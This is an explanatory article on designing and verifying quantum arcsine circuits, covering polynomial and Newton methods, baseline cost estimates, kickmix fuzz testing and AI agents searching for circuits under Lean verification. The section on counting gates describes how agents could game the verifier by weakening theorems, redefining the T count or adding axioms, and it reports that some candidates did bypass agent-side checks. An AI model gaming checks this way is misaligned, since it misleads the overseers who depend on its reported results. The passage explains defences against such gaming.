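The same four terms are less accurate as the polynomial's input approaches 0.5, where they are off by about 7 × 10⁻⁵. The Remez algorithm adjusts the coefficients to spread the error evenly, which reduces the largest error to about 4 × 10⁻⁷. For inputs above 0.5, the factor of 2 in the identity doubles this to about 8 × 10⁻⁷, which is more than six times the agents' limit of 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ even with a perfect square root.

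Both ranges can share one polynomial evaluation. The circuit first sets a flag if y is below 0.5. This takes a single Toffoli, because it only has to check that the integer bit and the bit worth 1/2 are both 0. The circuit then writes y² into the polynomial's input register in branches where the flag is set, and z = (1 − y)/2 in the others. The polynomial's input is the square of the number whose arcsine is needed. In the unflagged branches that number is √z, so the input is just z, and the circuit needs the square root only for the final multiplication. In that step, it multiplies the polynomial's result by y in the flagged branches and by √z in the others. In the unflagged branches, it then doubles the product and subtracts it from π/2.

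The square-root gates still have to run in every branch, including those where y is below 0.5. Häner et al. suggest that some algorithms could rescale their inputs to stay within ±0.5 and omit the square root, in exchange for a lower chance of success. In the linear-equations algorithm, for example, this would mean choosing a smaller C. With three pieces and an error of 10⁻⁷, the polynomial alone takes 7,784 Toffolis, the figure that McArdle et al. and Sanders et al. used in their comparisons.

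### A square root from repeated multiplication

Häner and colleagues compute 1/√z first and then multiply it by z to get √z. The inverse root is easier because Newton's method can find it without any division. Starting from an estimate x, each iteration replaces x with

x(1.5 − zx²/2).

If x is 1/√z, then zx² = 1 and the estimate doesn't change. If x is close to 1/√z, the new error is roughly proportional to the square of the old one, so each iteration about doubles the number of correct digits.

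The first estimate comes from a trick in the source code of the video game *Quake III Arena*, adapted here to fixed-point numbers. The position of the first 1 in the binary form of z shows roughly how large z is, which gives a power of two near 1/√z. Multiplying by a power of two only shifts the bits, so the circuit can do a first round of Newton's method without a full multiplication. For z = 0.05, the value from the example above, the estimates are:

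| Stage | Estimate of 1/√0.05 | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power of two | 4 | 0.47 |
| First round, using shifts | 4.4 | 0.072 |
| Iteration 1 | 4.4704 | 0.0017 |
| Iteration 2 | 4.472135 | 0.000001 |
| Iteration 3 | 4.472136 | below 10⁻¹² |

These figures ignore rounding. Multiplying the final estimate by 0.05 gives 0.2236068, the square root needed for y = 0.9. Häner and colleagues also tuned the constant 1.5 in the first iteration to 1.613 or 1.62 for most sizes of z. This lowers the worst errors enough to save one iteration at a given accuracy.

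Each iteration squares x, multiplies by z, subtracts the result from 1.5 and multiplies by x again. Erasing the three intermediate results takes two more multiplications and another subtraction. With 35-bit numbers, each iteration takes 10,608 Toffolis and the first estimate takes 3,850. The total for the first estimate and three iterations is 35,674 Toffolis, more than five times as many as the cubic.

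They also need more qubits than the cubic. The circuit keeps the first estimate and all three later ones until the end, because erasing an estimate requires the one before it. Three more registers hold intermediate results, for a total of seven 35-bit registers, or 245 qubits. Häner and colleagues describe their counts as upper bounds, since early iterations don't need all 35 bits when most of the digits are still wrong.

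Near y = 1, the inverse root 1/√z becomes too large for the register, which has only two bits to the left of the binary point. At the last grid point before 1, z is 2⁻²⁴ and 1/√z is 4,096. The circuit therefore computes a scaled-down inverse root, which loses some low-order bits and produces noise in the error plots for inputs above 0.5.

### How the baseline reaches 108 million

Shirobokov and colleagues chose a version of this design with 35-bit numbers, three Newton iterations and a degree-3 polynomial. The ten bits beyond the task's 25 protect against rounding errors. The 2018 multiplier saves gates by dropping digits that fall off the end of the register, and with 25-bit numbers this could cause an error of 25 grid steps in a single multiplication. With 35 bits, the error is at most about a thirtieth of a step.

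Shirobokov and colleagues count 17,304 Toffolis for the polynomial and the same number to reverse it. For the square root, they count 35,674 Toffolis for 1/√z and 2,094 for the multiplication by z, then double the total to include the reversal.

| Part | Toffolis | T gates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polynomial, forwards and backwards | 34,608 | 138,432 |
| Square root, forwards and backwards | 75,536 | 302,144 |
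| Total | 110,144 | 440,576 |

The polynomial needs 140 qubits and the square root needs 245. The two parts can reuse the same workspace, so the baseline uses the larger number. Multiplying 440,576 T gates by 245 qubits gives 107,941,120, or about 1.08 × 10⁸.

Shirobokov and colleagues call this a lower bound because it leaves out parts that a complete circuit would need. It has no gates for choosing between the two ranges, forming the polynomial's input, or combining the polynomial with the square root. By the 2018 formulas, these steps would add about 7,000 Toffolis. The count of 245 qubits also leaves out the registers needed to hold y, z and the polynomial's result while the square root runs. Three more 35-bit registers would bring the total to 350 qubits and the cost to about 154 million.

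The baseline is also less accurate than the task requires. Shirobokov and colleagues put its maximum error at about 10⁻⁶, or roughly eight grid steps, and attribute it to the square root. They cite a plot in which Häner and colleagues tested the square root at 2,000 evenly spaced points between 0 and 5. The polynomial alone can account for an error of nearly that size, so meeting the specification would require improving both the polynomial and the square root, which would probably take more gates.

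The baseline's figure of 17,304 Toffolis for the polynomial looks too high, however. Shirobokov and colleagues attribute it to the appendix on the arcsine, but the formulas there give 6,489 for these settings. The 2018 paper lists 17,304 in its table of options for exp(−x), for a cubic with 31 pieces, so the figure was probably copied from the wrong row. Replacing it with 6,489 would reduce the total from 110,144 Toffolis to 88,514.

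The 2018 paper also has a formula for the whole arcsine circuit, which gives a similar total:

| Part | Baseline | 2018 formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polynomial | 34,608 | 10,815 |
| Square root | 75,536 | 73,442 |
| Choosing and combining | left out | 6,983 |
| Total Toffolis | 110,144 | 91,240 |

The formula's total is for a routine that leaves √z and the polynomial's result in their registers. The agents' specification describes a fully reversible routine, which would need more gates to erase them. The missing parts make the baseline too low and the polynomial count makes it too high, so calling it a "lower bound" is not enough to show that the comparison is fair.

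The square root accounts for more than two thirds of the baseline's gates, and later work has concentrated on it. *Optimised T counts and active volume estimates for high- and low- level* (2025) keeps the piecewise polynomials but uses a square-root circuit that needs far fewer resources and reduces the total error. Shirobokov and colleagues mention a newer inverse-square-root circuit that could reduce the resources the baseline needs by up to a factor of three. The general design remains in use. *Trigonometric Functions*, part of the documentation for the quantum software library Qualtran, describes an arcsine routine with settings for the number of Newton iterations and the degree of the polynomial.

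### Shifting and adding instead of multiplying

*Quantum CORDIC* (Burge, Barbeau and Garcia-Alfaro, 2024) takes a different approach that avoids general multiplications. CORDIC, short for "coordinate rotation digital computer", is a family of methods for computing functions such as the arcsine using only bit shifts and additions. Engineers use these methods on small processors and programmable chips.

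The arcsine version starts with an arrow of length 1 lying along the horizontal axis and turns it until its height equals y. The total angle it has turned is then arcsin(y). The turns have fixed sizes that get smaller and smaller, and at each step the method only chooses a direction: up if the arrow is too low, down if it is too high. The sizes are angles whose tangents are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Turning an arrow with coordinates (u, v) by the i-th angle gives

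(u − v/2ⁱ, v + u/2ⁱ),

and dividing by 2ⁱ only shifts the bits.

Each turn also makes the arrow slightly longer. The standard remedy is to make every turn twice, which lengthens the arrow by a factor of exactly 1 + 1/4ⁱ. The method can then enlarge the target height by the same factor, using one more shift and addition. The table shows the first six double turns for y = 0.6, whose arcsine is 36.87 degrees. The heights are for an arrow scaled back to length 1.

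| Double turn | Angle so far | Height |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +53.13° | 53.13° | 0.800 |
| −28.07° | 25.06° | 0.424 |
| +14.25° | 39.31° | 0.633 |
| −7.15° | 32.16° | 0.532 |
| +3.58° | 35.74° | 0.584 |
| +1.79° | 37.53° | 0.609 |

In a superposition, the arrow can turn upward in one branch and downward in another, so the quantum circuit stores each direction in a qubit. Each qubit gives the sign of a known angle, so together they encode the arcsine.

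Burge and colleagues report that n-bit numbers require 5n − 1 qubits and fewer than 14n additions. The number of CNOT gates grows as n², and the number of layers of gates, which determines the running time if gates can run in parallel, grows as n log n. For 25 bits, the routine needs 124 qubits and fewer than 350 additions. At about 100 T gates per 25-bit addition, the additions would take up to 35,000 T gates. Multiplying that by the number of qubits gives a spacetime volume of roughly 4.3 million, which is about a twenty-fifth of the baseline's but almost 12 times that of the agents' circuit.

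Burge and colleagues' method uses few resources but is much less accurate. They found errors of up to 0.0389 in their own simulations with 16-bit numbers, and they recommend it for applications that need less precision. They gave no results for the kind of input in the agents' task, so Shirobokov and colleagues ran the published code and measured a maximum error of 9 × 10⁻³. That is about 72,000 times the specification's limit and 9,000 times the error they give for the 2018 design, which they kept as the baseline.

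## AI agents begin to design quantum arithmetic in 2026

People designed the 2018 arcsine circuit and its CORDIC alternative. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, until recently, researchers often spent months optimising a single subroutine by hand and proving step by step that it worked. Existing automatic optimisers typically apply rewrite rules that leave a circuit's action unchanged, which Gu and colleagues point out limits them to variations on the design they start from. Such a program might remove some gates from the 2018 arcsine, but it wouldn't replace the Newton iterations with another method or accept a slightly coarser polynomial to save a multiplication.

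Language models can make changes of that kind. In ordinary programming, an AI agent writes a program, a test harness runs it and returns a score, and the agent revises the program, often many times. This loop works only if the harness is fast and catches mistakes, because many of the agent's proposals are wrong. Large quantum circuits are very hard to test this way.

### Why quantum circuits are hard to test

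A direct simulation on an ordinary computer stores an amplitude for every pattern of bits, so each extra qubit doubles the memory needed. Forty qubits have about 1.1 trillion amplitudes, which fill roughly 18 terabytes at 16 bytes each. Khattar and colleagues put the practical limit at about 40 qubits. The agents' arcsine circuit has 100 qubits, so simulating it directly would require about 10³⁰ amplitudes.

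Testing one input at a time doesn't solve the problem in general. A Hadamard gate turns one bit pattern into two, so 50 of them in the middle of a circuit can turn a single input into 2⁵⁰ patterns, or about 10¹⁵. The simulator has to track all of them because they may interfere later. Probably no shortcut works for every circuit. Deciding whether two quantum circuits do the same thing is QMA-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP. Computer scientists don't expect even a quantum computer to solve all such problems efficiently.

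Arithmetic is easier to test because an arithmetic circuit doesn't have to create superpositions. It has to work on inputs in superposition, but if the input is a single number y, the output can be a single number too.

### Circuits that a laptop can follow

A kickmix circuit uses only operations that keep a single bit pattern single. They fall into four groups:

| Group | Operations | Effect on one bit pattern |
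| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible logic | NOT, CNOT, Toffoli, SWAP | Changes the bits |
| Phase gates | Z, CZ, CCZ, Z_POW, NEG | Keeps the bits and changes the phase |
| Measurement and reset | HMR, R | Sets a qubit to 0 and may flip the sign |
| Ordinary bits | Store 0, store 1, invert | Changes bits outside the quantum register |

The phase gates act only on states where all their control qubits are 1. Z, CZ and CCZ flip the sign, on one, two and three qubits respectively. Z_POW rotates the phase by a chosen angle, so it includes the T gate. Any operation in the table can also depend on earlier measurement results.

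To follow one input through the circuit, a simulator needs one bit per qubit, one bit per ordinary bit and a single phase. The arcsine circuit's 100 qubits therefore take 100 bits and a phase instead of 10³⁰ amplitudes. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of gates. Quantum gates act on each input in a superposition separately and add the results, so a circuit that gives the right bits and phase for every input is also right for every superposition of inputs.

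Many other quantum operations aren't allowed in a kickmix circuit. A Hadamard gate on its own splits a pattern in two, as does the rotation that follows the arcsine and turns an angle into an amplitude. So although the arcsine itself can be a kickmix circuit, the complete conversion from a stored number to an amplitude can't.

The Hadamard gate does appear inside HMR, pronounced "hammer", the measurement trick that erased the scratch qubit s in the three-input AND example. The minus sign that the trick can leave behind comes from the Hadamard, which changes a qubit holding ab to

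(|0⟩ + (−1)ᵃᵇ |1⟩)/√2.

A result of 1 picks out the second term with its sign, which the CZ gate then cancels. The simulator imitates the measurement by choosing 0 or 1 at random. For the input a = b = 1, it records the following:

| Step | s | Sign if the result is 0 | Sign if the result is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND of a and b into s | 1 | + | + |
| HMR on s | 0 | + | − |
| CZ on a and b, only after a result of 1 | 0 | + | + |

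For the other three inputs ab is 0, so the sign stays positive throughout.

If the designer forgets the CZ gate, the bits still come out right, but the sign is wrong in half of all runs with a = b = 1. With random inputs, the sign is wrong in one test out of eight, so the chance of missing the mistake in 100 tests is less than two in a million. A circuit should use the reset operation R only on a qubit that is already back at 0. If the qubit is 1, the simulator flips the sign at random, so resetting leftover values doesn't hide them.

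HMR saves gates only if the sign is easy to correct. For an AND, the correction is a single CZ, which needs no T gates. If the erased qubit held one bit of a long multiplication, the circuit might have to repeat much of the multiplication to compute which branches need the correction.

### What random tests can prove

If a circuit has few enough possible inputs, the simulator can test every one. Otherwise it tests a random sample, which is called fuzz testing. In each test, the output bits must be correct, every scratch qubit must be back at 0, and the phase must match its target.

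The harness computes the SHA-256 hash of the circuit file, a 256-bit number that changes completely if a single byte changes, and uses it to seed the random generator that produces the test inputs. Nobody can know the inputs before the circuit is finished, whereas an agent that found a fixed list could write a circuit that works only on the listed inputs. Anyone can regenerate the inputs afterwards. Someone could still add useless gates repeatedly until the hash happened to give easy inputs, so for contests Khattar and colleagues combine the hash with a secret number, which they can publish later to let others repeat the tests.

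A circuit that fails on a fraction ε of its inputs has a (1 − ε)ᴺ chance of passing N independent tests. With ε = 1% and N = 10,240, this is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Khattar and colleagues accept a chance of at most 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, that a circuit worse than the stated limit will pass. By that standard, passing all of 10,240 tests shows that the failure rate is below 1%, and passing all of 102,400 shows that it is below 0.1%.

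About 300 passed tests would be enough for the 95% confidence common in statistics. But about one in 20 circuits with a 1% failure rate would still pass that many tests, and an agent may try thousands of circuits. With a false-pass probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ per circuit, there would be almost no chance of a false pass even in a billion attempts.

Rare failures can affect a quantum algorithm's results by more than the failure rate. If the failing inputs hold a fraction ε of the probability, their part of the superposition is a vector of length √ε. In the worst case, the circuit reverses this vector, which puts the final state 2√ε away from the correct one. Khattar and colleagues use this to show that the probability of any later measurement result changes by at most 2√ε. That limit is 20 percentage points for a failure rate of 1% and about six points for 0.1%.

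This guarantee holds only if the test inputs have the same distribution as the inputs in the algorithm. Suppose an arcsine circuit is wrong for all 1,678 inputs beyond ±0.9999 and right for the rest. It has a 36% chance of passing 10,240 tests with inputs drawn evenly from −1 to 1. Its errors may do little harm in an algorithm whose inputs are spread just as evenly. But in quantum Metropolis sampling, every change that lowers the energy needs arcsin(1), so the circuit would fail on every such change.

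### From a test harness to a public contest

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues introduced kickmix circuits in March 2026 in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. They had designed an arithmetic circuit with applications in code-breaking and withheld it for security reasons. They published the simulator, the test harness and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the circuit passed the tests but does not reveal its design. Seeding the tests with the hash suits such a proof because no outsider has to choose the inputs. The security of such a proof depends on its software, and Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits found a bug in an earlier version that could have let someone prove a false claim.

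A public contest soon reused the simulator and harness for the same kind of circuit. The harness checked each entry in seconds and ranked it by qubit and Toffoli gate counts. According to Khattar and colleagues, more than 100 people took part, most of them without a background in quantum computing. They used AI coding agents to cut the Toffoli counts roughly in half.

Specialists had designed the original circuit, so this was a large improvement for a group of mostly newcomers. The harness made it possible by handling the part that had required expertise. Participants didn't need to understand why a circuit worked, and the organisers didn't need to trust them or study their designs. It's less clear how much the agents contributed compared with the people directing them, or how much of the improvement came from over 100 people working on the same problem.

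### Claude designs circuits for eight tasks

In October 2026, Gu and colleagues from Harvard University, Anthropic and the quantum computing company QuEra applied this kind of search to a wider range of problems. They built on the kickmix model and used Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's language models.

The search starts with a plain-language description of what a circuit has to do. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) explains in *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？* that Claude writes a Python program that produces the circuit. A separate evaluator checks the outputs, phases and scratch qubits, then returns any errors and a score, which Claude uses to revise the design. The search pursues several approaches at once and keeps the useful candidates.

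The score is the number of Toffoli gates multiplied by the peak number of qubits. If all of a circuit's T gates come from Toffolis, with four T gates per Toffoli, the score is a quarter of the spacetime cost Q · 𝒯, so such circuits rank in the same order on both measures.

One of the searches took about 53 hours. People wrote the initial instructions and occasionally asked Claude to explore more directions, but Anthropic says it worked largely on its own.

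The eight tasks come from numerical computation, chemistry, optimisation, physics simulation and number theory. They include calculating the electrical potential between particles, decoding Reed–Solomon error-correcting codes, and loading tables of data about the electrons in a molecule. In seven of the tasks, Claude's circuits needed both fewer Toffoli gates and fewer qubits than the best earlier designs. Anthropic reports that some improvements were tenfold or more.

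Reducing both counts is harder than reducing their product, since a designer can often lower one by raising the other. A circuit that reduces both is better no matter how a machine's builders weigh them.

The eighth task is modular inversion, which finds the reciprocal of a number in arithmetic that keeps only remainders. If the remainders come from division by 7, the inverse of 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1. On ordinary computers, a method called divsteps finds the inverse through a long series of simple steps, each of which applies one of several possible updates. A reversible circuit can't erase the record of these choices as an ordinary program can, and storing them all takes many qubits.

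Claude's design works out some of the earlier choices from the numbers left in the registers. This takes extra gates, so the design reconstructs only the choices that are easy to recover and stores the others. Gu and colleagues say that divsteps were previously impractical for reversible arithmetic. They present circuits with different balances of gates and qubits, so the improvement can't be given as a single factor.

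The inversion also takes advantage of permitted failures. The evaluator runs 100,000 random tests on the arithmetic routine that contains it and accepts up to 20 failures. The circuit carries out 533 rounds of divsteps, rather than the 590 proven to be enough for every input, and fails on inputs that need more than 533. By Khattar and colleagues' formula, 20 failures in 100,000 tests put the failure rate below about 0.15%.

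Gu and colleagues checked the 590-round limit and the mathematics of recovering the choices in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that verifies every step by machine. According to 林, these proofs don't cover the complete circuit or its gate count. The evidence that the whole circuit works therefore comes from the random tests.

An evaluator can contain mistakes too, and a search for the lowest score tends to find them. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, Crichigno and Flammia (2026) address this before the search begins. An AI agent and a researcher formulate the problem together, and the agent builds a program to verify solutions. They then test this verifier on a problem with a known answer, on published results and on solutions they have deliberately broken. Once it passes, nobody can change it during the search.

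Crichigno and Flammia applied the method to simulating physical systems rather than to arithmetic. Their agents looked for better ways to represent electrons with qubits, lay out a simulation on a device, and build a given operation from the available gates. Each agent submitted notes with its program, and later agents built on the ideas in those notes.

### Three benchmarks and a $150,000 contest

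A week after Gu and colleagues' paper, Khattar and colleagues at Google Quantum AI described a new version of the kickmix software and announced a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The contest has a prize pool of $150,000 and is open to people without experience in quantum computing.

The software can simulate up to 512 inputs at once by packing their bits together. On one processor core, it performs 60 billion gate operations a second, counting each gate once per input. In one example, it builds a circuit with 86 million gates in less than five seconds and runs it on 102,400 inputs in 150 seconds. An agent can therefore test a large design, revise it and test it again within minutes.

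The contest has three benchmarks, each based on a part of a quantum algorithm that uses many gates:

| Benchmark | Starting circuit | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse square root | 260 qubits, 7,735 Toffolis | All 3,133,452 inputs, 64 times each |
| Reed–Solomon decoding | 1,893 qubits, 5,725,461 Toffolis | 102,400 random inputs |
| Data tables for a molecule | Several circuits, at most 128 qubits each | Every table entry, 64 times each |

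The tests must be repeated because measurement results are random. If a missing correction gives the wrong sign half the time, a single run has a 50% chance of failing to detect it, and the chance that all 64 runs fail to detect it is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

The inverse square root uses more gates than any other part of the 2018 arcsine design. Here it is used to calculate the repulsion energy between two electrons, which is proportional to 1 divided by the distance between them. The circuit receives the square of that distance, x, calculates 1/√x, rotates the phase by a corresponding angle and then erases the calculation.

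The starting circuit begins by removing leading zeros from x in pairs. Each pair changes x by a factor of four and its square root by a factor of two, so the circuit can always work with a number between 1 and 4. For x = 17, that number is 17/16, or 1.0625. A cubic polynomial then gives a first estimate of the inverse root, and one Newton iteration improves it:

| Stage | Estimate of 1/√1.0625 | Relative error |
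| --- | --- | --- |
| Cubic polynomial | 0.970198 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One Newton iteration | 0.970142 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |

Dividing the result by 4 gives 1/√17, or about 0.242536. The benchmark permits a relative error of 6 × 10⁻⁸.

The version of the 2018 design in the arcsine baseline starts from a power of two and needs three Newton iterations. The cubic gives a much better starting estimate and takes 1,071 Toffolis, compared with 2,380 for the Newton iteration that follows. Both counts exclude erasing intermediate results. Using a better first estimate in place of a second iteration therefore saves Toffolis. Khattar and colleagues think the circuit could still be improved, and suggest trying a simpler polynomial, different coefficients or a polynomial that covers the whole range without a Newton iteration.

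The benchmarks are scored differently. For the inverse square root, the score is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates, with an added penalty for other phase rotations. The decoding benchmark squares the number of qubits, so using 1% fewer qubits lowers the score about as much as using 2% fewer gates. It also permits failures, because an ordinary computer can check the algorithm's final answers and throw away bad ones. A decoder that fails more often needs more runs, which raises its score. Even a perfect decoder receives a penalty of about 19%, because 102,400 tests can't rule out a failure rate just under 0.1%.

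The molecule benchmark concerns FeMo-co, a cluster of atoms in the enzyme that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Participants can change both the circuits and the approximate description of the molecule. That gives them more ways to save gates but also to exploit the score, for example with a degenerate description that makes the simulation look easier than it is. The rules therefore set minimum values for two quantities in the calculation. They also limit the error in the molecule's description, although passing that check doesn't guarantee an equally small error in the calculated energy.

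Khattar and colleagues had already tried the benchmarks with AI coding agents and found significant improvements over earlier designs. They report that their circuits for all three benchmarks improve on those published by others, and note that Gu and colleagues had independently studied many of the same problems. They are keeping the circuits secret until the contest ends, so the size of the improvements isn't public, but they have published the SHA-256 hash of their best result for each benchmark. Once they release the files, anyone can recompute the hashes to confirm that the circuits existed before the contest.

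Kickmix tests apply to one problem size at a time. If a circuit passes with 22-bit numbers, a 30-bit version may still fail. A human designer would usually prove that a design works for any number of bits. The tests also exclude gates that create superpositions inside a circuit, even where those gates would save resources. Khattar and colleagues suggest having agents submit machine-checked proofs with their circuits, which would remove both limits. The Gemini 4 agents began their arcsine search with kickmix circuits and then used Lean proofs to go beyond them.

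## How the Gemini 4 agents searched and how their circuits were checked

Arcsine was one of five problems that Shirobokov and colleagues gave to teams of AI agents. The others were a search problem and three physical simulations of a light-sensitive molecule, an enzyme that breaks down medicines, and a particle slowing down in fusion fuel. For each problem, researchers specified in Lean what a circuit had to do, agents looked for circuits that needed fewer resources, and an automatic verifier checked the results.

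### A specification with gaps

The specification is a Lean file. For arcsine, it states the theorem that the circuit carries out the 25-bit task described earlier within the permitted error. It also defines how to count the resources the circuit uses. The file has the word "sorry", Lean's placeholder for missing code, where the circuit, the number of scratch qubits and the proofs should go. The agents have to replace every "sorry" with working Lean code.

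Each researcher ran a separate team of Gemini 4 agents and chose its software framework, models, instructions and division of labour. The simplest team was a single agent that revised one design. Larger teams had separate agents for designing subroutines, analysing errors and writing Lean proofs. Agents could use any tools, including simulations, numerical optimisation and remote computing clusters.

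Shirobokov and colleagues put their own knowledge into the specifications. They didn't suggest designs or steer the research while it was under way, although the system would have allowed both. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026), a Chinese news report, researchers also oversaw the agents' progress. People affected the arcsine result by fixing the number format and error limit, deciding to begin with kickmix tests, and later telling the agents to move to Lean. Afterwards, they figured out how the winning circuits worked.

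### A wiki, and a conference every four hours

Teams shared results on a wiki with one directory for each problem. It held the best verified circuit so far, Lean files proving useful intermediate facts, and notes that labelled ideas as verified, promising or dead ends. Any new run could start from the best circuit. Lean checked the circuits and the partial proofs, but the notes were summaries that were reviewed without being checked in Lean.

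A new circuit normally had to lower the cost by at least 5% to replace the record, so that teams didn't keep adjusting to small changes. For a 100-qubit design like the final arcsine circuit, that would mean removing about 185 T gates. A smaller saving could qualify if the Lean code also became at least 20% shorter. Proofs grow as agents build on earlier ones. Long files take Lean longer to check and may exceed the amount of text an agent can handle at once.

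The notes on dead ends gave the reason an idea had failed, such as a numerical counterexample or a Lean proof. One note proving that a shortcut couldn't work stopped two proposals from other teams.

The agents met every four hours in an online forum, which Shirobokov and colleagues call a conference. There they asked questions, criticised one another's claims and proposed designs for other teams to try. The rules encouraged direct replies because agents on a shared board otherwise tend to post status reports that nobody answers. A conference claim did not count until a team had proved it and published it on the wiki.

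Seven teams searched for a better molecule simulation, and the record changed hands eight times after the first team's initial run. The largest single saving, 34%, came from an idea that one team proposed at a conference and a second team refined and proved.

For the period when both channels were active, Shirobokov and colleagues traced every verified saving in the three simulations to the source of its new idea. On average, 61% of the cost reduction came from ideas within a team, 24% from conferences, and 15% from other teams' wiki entries or Lean files. These percentages use a logarithmic scale, on which every halving of the cost counts equally. The combined share from other teams ranged from 13% for the fusion circuit to 63% for the enzyme. A team working alone might eventually have found some of the same ideas, so the percentages don't measure how much sharing helped. Credit was also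 hard to divide because one proof often combined ideas from several places.

There is no such breakdown for arcsine. Shirobokov and colleagues report that a multi-agent system ran the kickmix search and that the agents working in Lean started from the best circuit from that search. They don't report whether any of the ideas came from the wiki or a conference.

### Proving what a program does

Proofs would still be necessary even with a large quantum computer. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QEDIA*, point out that programmers usually find mistakes by running a program and inspecting it partway through. This is difficult on a quantum computer because measuring a state can change it and copying it is impossible. A proof avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require running the program.

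Both groups use Hoare triples, a notation first developed for ordinary software, to state what a program does. The triple {A} P {B} means that if condition A holds before program P runs, P will finish and condition B will hold afterwards. For example, {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4} is true.

The circuit that computed the AND of a, b and c with a scratch qubit s shows how such a proof works. Its first Toffoli gate writes ab into s, and its second writes the AND of s and c into t. The proof starts from the condition that t ends up holding abc and works backwards, finding what must have been true before each gate. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR.

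| Point in the circuit | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| After both gates | t = abc |
| Before the second gate | t ⊕ sc = abc |
| Before the first gate | t ⊕ (s ⊕ ab)c = abc |

The last condition simplifies to t = sc, which is true whenever s and t both start at 0. This proves the result for all eight combinations of a, b and c without testing any of them.

The condition at the bottom of the table is the weakest precondition, the least that must be true at the start for the program to succeed. Shirobokov and colleagues' Lean library has a function that computes it for any program in the library's language, including programs with measurements and loops. They had to write this part from scratch because Lean's existing tools assume that any two conditions have a single weakest condition that implies both, and quantum conditions don't always have one.

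A quantum state can also partly satisfy a condition. The state 0.6|0⟩ + 0.8|1⟩ satisfies "the qubit is 0" to a degree of 0.36, the probability that a measurement gives 0. A quantum triple therefore requires that, for every starting state, the state after the program satisfies B to at least the degree that the starting state satisfies A.

Ren and colleagues give the example of a program that tries to apply a gate and measures a scratch qubit to check whether it worked. Each attempt succeeds with probability 3/4, and a failed attempt leaves the data unchanged. They state in a triple that the program succeeds within N attempts with probability at least 1 − 4⁻ᴺ, which is 98.4% for three attempts.

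Conditions can also refer to superpositions, so a proof can rule out wrong signs that a direct measurement would miss. In Shirobokov and colleagues' library, a subroutine with scratch qubits is correct if it returns them to 0 and gives every possible condition on the result at least as high a value as the ideal operation does. Suppose b = 1, a is in an equal superposition with a plus sign, and the designer has forgotten the CZ gate needed after measuring s. The sign flips in half of all runs. The condition "a is in the superposition with a plus sign" should have a value of 1 but has a value of only 0.5, so nobody can prove the faulty circuit correct.

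QEDIA, which appeared in October 2026, also used AI agents, which wrote a Lean library and proofs for eleven quantum programs under human supervision. Shirobokov and colleagues' library can also be used to prove bounds on the resources a program uses, which are needed when searching for circuits that use fewer resources.

### Counting gates and catching false proofs

The library represents a circuit as a sequence of gates on a fixed number of wires. The number of wires is the number of qubits, and it is part of the circuit's type in Lean. Adding up the T gates in the sequence gives the T-gate count.

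Measurements add nothing to the gate count. If later gates depend on a measurement result, the library counts the gates for whichever result needs more. A CZ correction adds no T gates, but a correction that used a Toffoli gate would add four T gates, even if only half of all runs needed it.

An agent can also lower the T count it reports without improving the circuit. It might weaken the theorem, change a definition, add the target result as an axiom, or switch off part of Lean's checking. For instance, if an agent could redefine the T count as zero, it could prove that any circuit uses no T gates.

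To prevent this, a verifier outside the agents' environment replays every submission in a clean sandbox. It uses Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, to check that the theorem and every definition it depends on match a frozen copy of the specification. The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms and can't contain "sorry". The proved cost must equal the number the agent claimed.

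Some candidates had bypassed the checks on the agents' side, and others had broken proofs or inaccurate estimates. The verifier and criticism at the conferences filtered them out. The verifier also checked every circuit before it went onto the wiki, so teams could build on each other's proofs without reading through them first.

### What the proof leaves to people

If Lean and the verifier work properly, an accepted arcsine circuit meets its specification for all 2⁵⁰ possible values of the two data registers. People still have to judge whether the specification describes the right task.

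A loose specification could easily let a useless circuit pass. In the enzyme problem, the circuit has to estimate the energy of a molecule's state. If the specification had required only the lowest energy, a circuit with no gates could have passed by always outputting that one number. The specification therefore requires the same circuit to work for every state within a certain range of energies. During the project, agents and researchers found flaws in some specifications and fixed them by revising the files.

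For arcsine, a reader has to decide whether the gate definitions match quantum mechanics, whether the error limit suits the intended use, and whether qubits multiplied by T gates is a sensible measure of resource use. The proof covers only the new circuit, and the baseline's resource use is an estimate, so Lean has not verified the factor of 290.

The arcsine specification is for 25-bit numbers only, so an arcsine for 30-bit numbers would need another circuit and another proof.

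Shirobokov and colleagues published their library, the specifications and the verified solutions in a public GitHub repository called formal-quantum-computation. Google released them to help others build on the work, according to らぼまる's *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026), a Japanese news summary. Someone who doubts a result can read the specification and the definitions behind it, and use Lean to check the much longer solution.

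### Why arcsine could be tested

Arcsine was the only one of the five problems that the agents could largely solve by testing. The table gives the size of the final circuit for each problem.

| Problem | Qubits | T gates | Improvement on baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arcsine | 100 | 3,698 | 290-fold |
| Enzyme | 333 | 1.3 billion | 2.49-fold |
| Fusion fuel | 4,338 | 106 billion on average | 11.8-fold |
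| Light-sensitive molecule | 6,033 | 100 billion | 8.22-fold |
| Parallel search | Any number | Not counted | Up to 2.57-fold |

Kickmix gates are enough to compute an arcsine, so an ordinary computer can test the circuit quickly. There are also few inputs to test, because the register for y can hold only about 34 million values. Khattar and colleagues reported that their simulator performs 60 billion gate operations a second. At that speed, one processor core could test a circuit with 20,000 gates in total on every y, each with a random b, in about 11 seconds.

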